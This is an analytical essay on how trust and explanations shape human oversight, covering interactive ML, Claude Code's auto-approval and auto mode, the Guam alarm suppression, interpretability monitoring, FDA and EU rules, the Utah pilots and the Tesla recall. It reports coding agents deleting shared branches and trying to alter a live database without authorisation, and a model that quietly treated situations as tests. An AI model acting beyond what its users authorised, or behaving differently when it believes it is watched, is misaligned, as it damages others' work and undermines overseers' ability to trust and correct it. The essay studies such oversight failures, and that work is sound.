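An explanation can help users give developers corrections, which are more useful than approval. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, an email program that sorted messages into folders and showed which words had led to each choice. Users could correct the program through the explanation itself by adding words, removing them or dragging a bar to change how strongly a word counted towards each folder.

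The program used a simple classifier that estimates how likely each word is to appear in each folder:

P(word in folder) = (occurrences of the word + *p*) / (occurrences of all listed words + sum of all *p*)

The number *p* normally equals 1 and keeps an unseen word from getting a probability of zero. When a user dragged a bar upwards, the program raised *p*, as if the word had appeared more often in that folder. Suppose ten listed words occur 40 times in total in a hockey folder and 40 times in a baseball folder, and "ice" appears once in each. Its probability is 2/50, or 0.04, in both, so it doesn't help the classifier choose between them. If the user raises *p* for hockey from 1 to 5, that probability becomes 6/54, or 0.11, and each appearance of "ice" in any later message favours hockey by almost three to one.

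Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little programming experience half an hour to improve a classifier that sorted messages into folders, starting from only ten labelled messages. Forty people used EluciDebug, which included explanations. The other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only move messages to the right folder. The EluciDebug group scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. Their classifiers also scored higher, averaging 0.85 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect, although they had labelled only 47 messages each, compared with 182 in the other group.

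Plain labelling did better in one comparison. When the researchers later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, instead of a short list, the group without explanations scored 0.94 and the EluciDebug group 0.87. The EluciDebug group never did worse for the same number of actions, so the other group's advantage came from having more labels. Corrections through explanations are most valuable when examples are scarce or the user has little time.

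This worked partly because people could easily tell whether a message was about hockey, so their corrections rested on knowledge and not on how convincing the program sounded. It also worked because the explanation showed the actual quantities the classifier used. Kulesza and colleagues call this soundness and list it among their principles, along with completeness, easy reversal and visible effects from each correction. A language model's written rationale is not guaranteed to be sound, so editing a sentence in the coding assistant's note might not change whatever led it to write the code.

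### What correcting a system does to trust

People often want to correct the systems they use, but doing so can lower their trust in them. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) studied this effect with a simulated system that detected objects in images. People who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response.

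*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) extended the same researchers' earlier work. In the first of its three experiments, 107 people reviewed a face detection system that was right 80% of the time throughout. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed. Whether people believed the system was learning from them made no difference.

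The evidence on trust is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The trust questionnaire showed no significant difference between the groups, and the difference in estimated accuracy was borderline (p = .050). Some of the data came from the 2020 study, so the experiment is not a fully independent test.

In the other two experiments, a system sorted textbook passages by subject, and some people corrected its list of the most relevant words. Correcting the list had no measurable effect on trust. Estimates of accuracy rose over time, whereas in the face task they had fallen. Actual accuracy did not change in either task. Honeycutt and colleagues think that fixing an obvious mistake makes it memorable, while choosing relevant words feels more like teaching the system one's own view. That is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways too, and a passage's subject is as much a matter of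 fact as a face's position.

### Showing what feedback changed

If people cannot tell whether their feedback helped, they may accept an update that makes the system worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested ways to show people whether their feedback had helped. In their study, 280 people watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. After each of five rounds, the software chose a new version of the agent that better matched the corrections. In a group that received every update automatically, only 65% of the updates improved the agent's average performance across 18 boards.

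The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had given their corrections, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest score difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the original board. The original board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board.

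People who saw the original board also rated the display higher on how well it showed the effect of their feedback (5.06 against 4.55 for the third group). Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly. A team that chose a display by user ratings would again favour the one that left more harmful updates in place.

A practical weakness of the better display is that the software needed a correct way to score the agent to find the board with the largest difference in scores. It could have used the same scoring to reject harmful updates without the user. Where no such score exists, as with most personal advice, a developer could show users the cases in which the old and new versions behave most differently and let them judge. The study did not test this approach.

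## How trust changes the permissions and warnings a system runs with

Approval clicks can change the next version of a model, and trust can also change the settings of the current one. A programmer who no longer reads a coding assistant's changes can turn off its approval prompts, and the assistant's developer can remove them for everyone. An organisation that no longer trusts an alarm can silence it. These settings often stay in place after the trust or distrust that led to them has changed.

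### More freedom, more interruptions

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks users by default to approve each command or change to a file. Users can instead turn on full auto-approval, which lets it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

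Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. Users with around ten sessions of experience did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

Anthropic thinks that experienced users supervise differently, and not necessarily less. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Users may instead grow tired of the prompts and stop paying attention, much as the operators Muir and Moray studied monitored automation less the more they trusted it.

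The interruptions are evidence against the most pessimistic version of that second reading, because someone who has stopped watching altogether cannot step in. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%). But 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Interruptions of these last two kinds are weak evidence of whether anyone was looking for mistakes. The breakdown also combines new and experienced users, and Claude, the model behind the agent, classified the reasons.

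The averages could also combine two different groups of users. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run on full auto-approval and nobody interrupts those. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, an overall interruption rate of 9% would mean a rate of 15% in the other sessions (0.09/0.6). Some users would be supervising closely while others had stopped, and the averages would not show the difference.

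The figures also may not show individuals changing their habits. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been readier to auto-approve from the start, and people who had a bad experience may have left. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It adds that the default setting pushes newcomers towards approving each step, so some of the later change may be people adjusting the product to a preference they already had.

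The best evidence that users were right to give the agent more freedom comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December, their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude also judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and people who work at an AI company probably know its agent's weaknesses better than most users.

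Users may also leave part of the supervision to the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only if it stops at the right moments, which Anthropic says it may not. When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to check complex work less closely, even though it is harder to check.

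Anthropic's reading is probably right about many experienced users, in the limited sense that they still watch the agent and step in. But the study did not count the errors that users missed, so it cannot show whether experienced users catch as large a share of the agent's errors as new users do. To find out, a developer could ask experts to audit a random sample of sessions and compare the share of errors caught by users at each level of experience. Even then, the answer might apply only to software, where people can test the agent's work before releasing it.

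### What the developer concludes

Anthropic also concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". That would mean users rely on the agent too little.

Part of the evidence comes from very long turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each release. Anthropic therefore suspects that growing trust contributed, along with more ambitious tasks and product improvements. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

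Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic notes that this figure is not directly comparable with turn length, because it measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. A 50% success rate also gives users little reason to stop supervising the agent. The smooth rise in turn length suggests that users could have given the agent more freedom earlier, but it does not show that they should have.

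### Replacing the approval prompt

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company worried about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users avoided the prompts by turning off all permission checks, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Inside the company, agents had deleted shared branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction and had tried to alter a live database.

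The 93% acceptance rate does not by itself show fatigue. Suppose one action in 1,000 goes beyond what the user has authorised. An attentive user who refused only those actions would accept 99.9% of prompts. Users who accept 93% refuse 70 in 1,000, so at least 69 of those refusals must have some other cause, such as a harmless change that the user didn't want. If users were refusing changes like that, they were also using the prompts to steer the work.

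Auto-approval removes the user's chance to refuse an action when prompted. If a turn contains three prompts and the user has a 7% chance of refusing each, they will refuse at least one in about 20% of turns (1 − 0.93³). Experienced users interrupt only four more turns per hundred than new users do. The number of prompts is invented, and many refusals may have been trivial, but the comparison shows how interruptions can rise while total supervision falls.

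Anthropic responded by building a mode in which a model approves most actions in the user's place. When the company tested the mode on 10,000 real actions that Claude Code had taken for employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. Anthropic does not show the approving model the agent's own justifications, because they could lead it to allow something it should block.

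With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Whether the change makes a user safer depends on how many overreaching actions that person would have stopped. The table assumes that 10 of every 10,000 actions overreach. The figures for the two users who see prompts are invented, but the last row uses the miss rate Anthropic measured.

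| Who approves actions | Overreaching actions stopped | Overreaching actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10 |
| A tired user | 50% | 5 |
| A careful user | 95% | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's approving model | 83% | 1.7 |

People who had turned off all the checks gain the most. Tired users also gain, and they no longer have to click through prompts. Careful users save time but let more than three times as many overreaching actions through. Anthropic largely agrees and calls the mode a substantial improvement for the first group and "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. It advises against replacing careful human review with the mode when an agent works on high-stakes infrastructure.

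The people who save time don't always bear the damage. A deleted branch may contain the work of a colleague who had no say in the setting. The benefit also shrinks if the new mode leads users to give the agent more to do. In the example, a tired user who runs three times as many actions under the new mode is back to about five overreaching actions.

Cursor, which also makes a coding agent, has introduced a similar mode. Its model blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in that mode include at least one interruption for the user. Both figures measure inconvenience, so a developer that judged the mode by them alone could improve its results by blocking fewer actions.

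Moving approval from users to a model also changes what people can learn. When users approved actions themselves, developers could tell from their refusals that something was wrong, though not always what. Once a model takes over, users see fewer of the agent's proposals and may not discover that the model should have stopped an action until the damage appears. Their trust in the arrangement can therefore rise simply because they see less of what the agent proposes.

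### The silenced warning at Guam

Distrust can also lead people to turn off a system's warnings. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit high ground while approaching Guam's airport at night, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The radar system at Guam included a minimum safe altitude warning, software that alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. It did not alert controllers to flight 801 because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had suppressed its warnings almost everywhere around the island.

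The system covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar when the FAA installed it in 1990. In 1993, technicians evaluated new software that suppressed all alerts within 54 nautical miles. The FAA began using the software in February 1995, which left warnings active only in a ring one nautical mile wide. The ring was far from the runway and made up less than 4% of the original area.

FAA representatives described the change as a temporary way to reduce false alarms, but when accident investigators asked for the records, the agency could not explain its specific reasons. *Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's later summary of the accident, attributes the change to "reliability concerns".

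The temporary fix lasted two and a half years. The FAA noted it in a July 1995 evaluation but required no action, because the agency had no established policy on how to operate these warnings. A software update in April 1996 kept the restriction, and another evaluation a year later did not mention it.

According to the official conclusions in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), a working warning system would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, judged that this was enough time for the radar controller to alert the airport tower, the tower to alert the crew and the crew to avoid the accident. Avoiding it would still have depended on everyone reacting promptly, and the radar controller had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it over to the tower.

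The Board held the crew mainly responsible. The captain had not adequately briefed or flown the approach, and the first officer and flight engineer had not effectively monitored the captain. Fatigue and poor training contributed to those failures, and the FAA's suppression of the warnings contributed to the accident.

The captain also seems to have been confused about whether the glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway, was working. It was out of service, and the crew had enough information to know to ignore it. The same accident may therefore have involved too much trust in one system and too little in another.

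The distrust had some basis. After the crash, the FAA restored the warnings and adjusted the software to reduce false alerts, but controllers still received about 18 a day. At that rate, they would have heard about 16,000 during the two and a half years of suppression. That many false alarms would give people good reason to doubt the next one, although nobody knows whether the earlier rate was the same.

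Switching an alarm off is worse than doubting it, because a sceptical controller who still hears the alarm may discover that it is sometimes right. Switching it off removes that evidence and also silences the alarm for controllers who never distrusted it.

The FAA restored full coverage 17 days after the crash, so it could probably have reduced the false alarms earlier without suppressing nearly all the warnings. It could also have kept recording alerts silently while technicians worked on the software, to learn how often the alerts were justified. Anthropic's change at least replaced the check that tired people out with another one.

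### Developers as readers of explanations

Developers also use explanations to decide how much freedom to give a model, and they can trust those explanations too much or too little. They usually monitor a model by reading what it writes, including its written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's researchers worry that this will become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

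Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, used to concentrate on explaining their mechanisms completely. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar shift in their team at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. The first receives a long list of numbers that represents the activity at one moment, and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction as close as possible to the original:

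internal activity → written description → reconstructed activity

If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain information about the original activity. But the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. A description could therefore include a false detail, as long as the second model can still reconstruct the numbers from the rest.

Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Its descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. Because a description can be wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with independent methods. They also tried the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so they knew what an investigation should find. AI agents that used the tool did better than the comparison agents.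 This is good evidence that the tool helps, but auditors of an ordinary model have no known answer to check their findings against.

Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to help monitor models already in use. The tools can catch problems that reading the output would miss, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

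A developer who accepts Lindsey's assessment has reason to investigate a worrying description, but not to drop other checks after a reassuring one. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a serious problem, and a monitor flags 60% of those sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. A flagged session then has about a 6% chance of containing a serious problem, compared with 0.1% for a random session, so it is well worth examining. But reviewers will look at about 17 harmless sessions for every problem they find, and the monitor will miss 40% of the problems. After a few months, they may want to make the monitor less sensitive, as the FAA did at Guam. They could work out how much time this would save by counting the false alarms, but to learn how many more problems they would miss, they would also have to examine some unflagged sessions.

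## Laws and regulators' rules on explanation and oversight

In medicine, transport and public services, the law may require an approval step that a developer could otherwise remove in a single release. Such a rule changes the deployment policy for every product it covers, and legislators usually have to write it before anyone knows how carefully people will check the system's outputs.

### Software that a doctor can check

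In the United States, medical software that counts as a device falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which may have to review it before it goes on sale. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some of the software that advises health professionals. The current guidance on the exemption, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version that was three weeks old. To qualify, software has to meet all four of the law's criteria:

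1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

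The fourth criterion gives developers a financial reason to explain their software's advice. The FDA recommends that they describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and show which data are missing. In one of the agency's examples, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, identifies the guideline behind the list, and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. A doctor can check those details and criteria against the patient's file.

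Checking also takes time, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion. The FDA notes that urgency worsens automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the US law firm Covington, the agency used to consider urgency under the third criterion, so moving it to the fourth changes little. The guidance still does not make clear which decisions count as time-critical.

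Software that recommends a single option normally fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA revised the guidance in early January without asking for public comment. Its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

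The main weakness of the fourth criterion is that it concerns what the developer intends doctors to be able to do rather than what they actually do. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests, but it does not generally ask for evidence that doctors reject wrong advice. That evidence matters because explanations can themselves increase overreliance. A product could also continue to qualify years after doctors stopped reading its reasons closely. The health secretary can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. But device makers' duty to report serious malfunctions does not cover exempt software, so the government may be slow to find out about problems.

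### The EU's duty to make oversight possible

In the United States, being easy to check helps software avoid regulation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead requires systems already classed as high-risk to be easy to check. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state how accurate it is and describe known circumstances in which it could cause harm. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible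 tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Few laws address overreliance as directly as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal. A recruiter can know about automation bias and still approve a recommendation without reading it. Ventura and colleagues found that showing people examples of an AI's predictions in advance had no reliable effect on how well their trust matched its performance. A paragraph about automation bias in a manual would probably do no better. The broader duty to make oversight effective could require more, such as evidence that overseers catch errors, but Article 14 sets no minimum.

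The Act is more concrete about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person misses 30% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), but if the second always defers to the first, both will miss 30%. The benefit of a second check therefore depends on whether deployers ensure that the two people judge independently.

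Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, the right to an explanation. The right covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses of AI. It applies when a decision based on the AI system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but need not explain every step of the model's calculation.

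Complaints from rejected applicants could help a bank correct its errors. A rejected applicant has a strong reason to check the explanation and knows facts that the bank's employee may not, such as that the bank has confused two people with the same name. But people rarely complain about mistakes in their favour. A bank that relied only on complaints to find errors would hear about good customers it had turned away, but not about loans it should have refused, at least until borrowers stopped paying.

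Nobody can yet measure how well the high-risk rules work, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed their start from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A bank will often need the provider's documentation to explain a decision, so the right to an explanation is unlikely to achieve much before the provider's duties apply.

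### Utah's staged release

Utah is trying to loosen oversight as evidence accumulates. A pilot that began in October 2026 lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The risks are fairly low. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

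Suppose the AI gets through a stage without a single error. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, known as the 95% upper bound:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The table also includes a case with 250 prescriptions because the company Doctronic used that number in an earlier Utah pilot. The last column shows the bound if the physician notices only half the errors, which is twice as high.

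| Prescriptions with no error found | Upper bound if the physician notices every error | Upper bound if the physician notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Even after a perfect first stage, the AI could therefore still get about three prescriptions in every 100 wrong. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, particularly if the usual mistake is choosing one that works slowly. But a perfect first stage would be weak evidence about rare, serious errors. If one patient in 1,000 has something more dangerous than acne and the AI always misses it, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have it. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the company doesn't change the model.

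A perfect record is also unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with exactly 4%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 cases would be under 2%. Four disagreements in 100 cases would put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 9%. Not every disagreement is an error, because two good doctors can disagree about acne, so someone has to decide which ones are errors. Agreement also overstates the AI's accuracy if doctors see its choice before forming their own view. A stronger test would have doctors prescribe before seeing the AI's choice, at least for some patients, and then compare the two.

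The final stage depends heavily on the size of the weekly sample. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and 0.5% are wrong. A random sample of 20 has a 9.5% chance of including an error, so it would take ten or eleven weeks on average to find the first one, and by then more than 50 patients would have received a wrong prescription. A sample of 100 has a 39% chance of including an error each week.

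The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, limits the pilot to 12 months unless the parties extend it. The contract also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output. This safeguard is useful because it gives Nolla a reason to find errors even if the reviewing physicians become inattentive.

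The Doctronic pilot, which covers prescription renewals, had already led to a dispute over staged review. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by Dinsmore, another US law firm, describes the pilot's rules, under which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and later a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with one drug may be weak evidence about another. But in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, and objected that the state had not consulted the board beforehand (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

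Utah refused to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase, and that the state could cancel the pilot. The argument from physician review is weak because it doesn't cover the later phases, which have no prior approval. The argument from safety requirements and the power to cancel is much better if the state decides in advance what result would stop the pilot.

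Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed FDA review. Under the FDA's guidance, it appears to be a device because it analyses images for a medical purpose and, after the first stage, issues prescriptions to patients before any doctor sees them. Even if it is a device, the FDA might not enforce the rules.

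### A recall over drivers' attention

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay attentive and ready to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, spent more than two years investigating crashes with Autopilot on. ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that NHTSA looked at roughly 1,000 crashes and found that the system gave drivers a false sense of security. In at least 13 fatal crashes, drivers appeared to have misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen.

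In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, accepting that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that the company still disagreed with the regulator's findings. The remedy was a software update. According to Tesla's description, quoted by Teslarati, a news site that covers the company, drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention eventually lose access to Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. This fits the developer-level loop, since users' overreliance led a regulator to press for a change and the developer responded by restricting the users.

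Within five months, NHTSA doubted that this had worked, and it opened a new investigation on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and attributes the agency's concerns to crashes after the update and to preliminary tests by the agency. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Drivers who trust Autopilot too much are probably the least likely to opt in and the most likely to switch the restriction off.

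PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) describes one of the tests, in which NHTSA compared cars without the update to updated cars with the camera covered and found no difference in when driver warnings began. Covering a camera is easy, so a driver who finds the warnings annoying can remove much of the update's benefit.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles (98.8%) had received the update by January 2026. Delivering the fix as software made this excellent completion rate for a recall possible, but the rate measures only delivery. To show that the update worked, NHTSA would need to compare drivers' attention, or crashes per mile with Autopilot on, before and after it. The count of 20 crashes is not enough by itself, because it doesn't show how many crashes would have happened without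 the update.

A crash while automation is in use may also have causes other than overreliance. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that the car had been using an automated driving feature. A month later, the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed. A regulator that tightened the rules after the first report might have addressed the wrong cause.

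### Can oversight rules license flawed systems?

Autopilot is legal on the assumption that an attentive driver will correct it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that similar assumptions do harm in public services. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, while others stress officials' discretion or demand that their involvement be meaningful.

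Green objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, since they often follow bad advice and override good advice. Green also argues that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could leave people worse off. Suppose an agency's staff decide 12% of cases wrongly, and an algorithm would decide 15% wrongly. The agency should not adopt the algorithm alone, but it adopts it with oversight because it expects overseers to catch half the algorithm's errors, which would lower the error rate to 7.5%. If the overseers catch only a tenth, the rate is 13.5%. The rule requiring oversight has then made the outcome worse, because without it the agency would have kept its old method.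 Adopting the algorithm with oversight reduces errors only if overseers catch more than a fifth of the algorithm's errors.

Green would therefore shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would be slow, and an agency might struggle to test oversight of a system it has not yet used. A staged pilot like Utah's could supply some of the evidence if it measures how many errors the reviewers miss.

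If the agency would adopt the algorithm anyway, catching a tenth of its errors is better than catching none. This argument is right about systems already in use, but it does not answer Green's point about the decision to adopt them. Defenders also argue that a human overseer can hear an appeal or take responsibility, even if they catch few errors. I find this persuasive only where the overseer has enough time and authority to change the result.

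The best evidence for oversight comes from studying overseers at work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child-protection hotline whose staff saw an algorithm's risk score for each case. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. It probably helped that they had other information, including what the caller had said. Some systems could therefore meet Green's burden of proof, most plausibly those whose overseers have independent evidence about each case.

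### Overseers who lose their skills

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are for the rare cases when they have to step in. For example, a programmer who has spent a year approving a coding assistant's changes may be worse at finding faults in them.

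Agents make oversight harder because they take many steps quickly, and their users have to supervise them while pursuing their own goals. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn that training on tired users' approvals can reward summaries that are even easier to approve without thought. The EU's rules and others like them list what overseers must be able to do, but Mitchell and colleagues say these rules barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

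The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence on agents is users' own accounts. There is more direct evidence from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop, and spotting growths is a different skill from supervising an agent. Still, the drop is large enough to take the worry seriously.

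Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but note that a tired person still has to read them. The third is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on users' preferences can't achieve it if users prefer confident, agreeable output.

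The reply about adaptation is the least convincing of these, because overseers could also adapt by learning which of an agent's actions deserve attention. Anthropic's experienced users may be doing that, since they approve fewer steps but interrupt more often. The argument about tiredness is stronger, and it leads to remedies that regulators could require. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and a rule that nobody oversees output they stand to gain from. These measures work even when an overseer's judgement has already declined.

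### Measuring whether overseers catch errors

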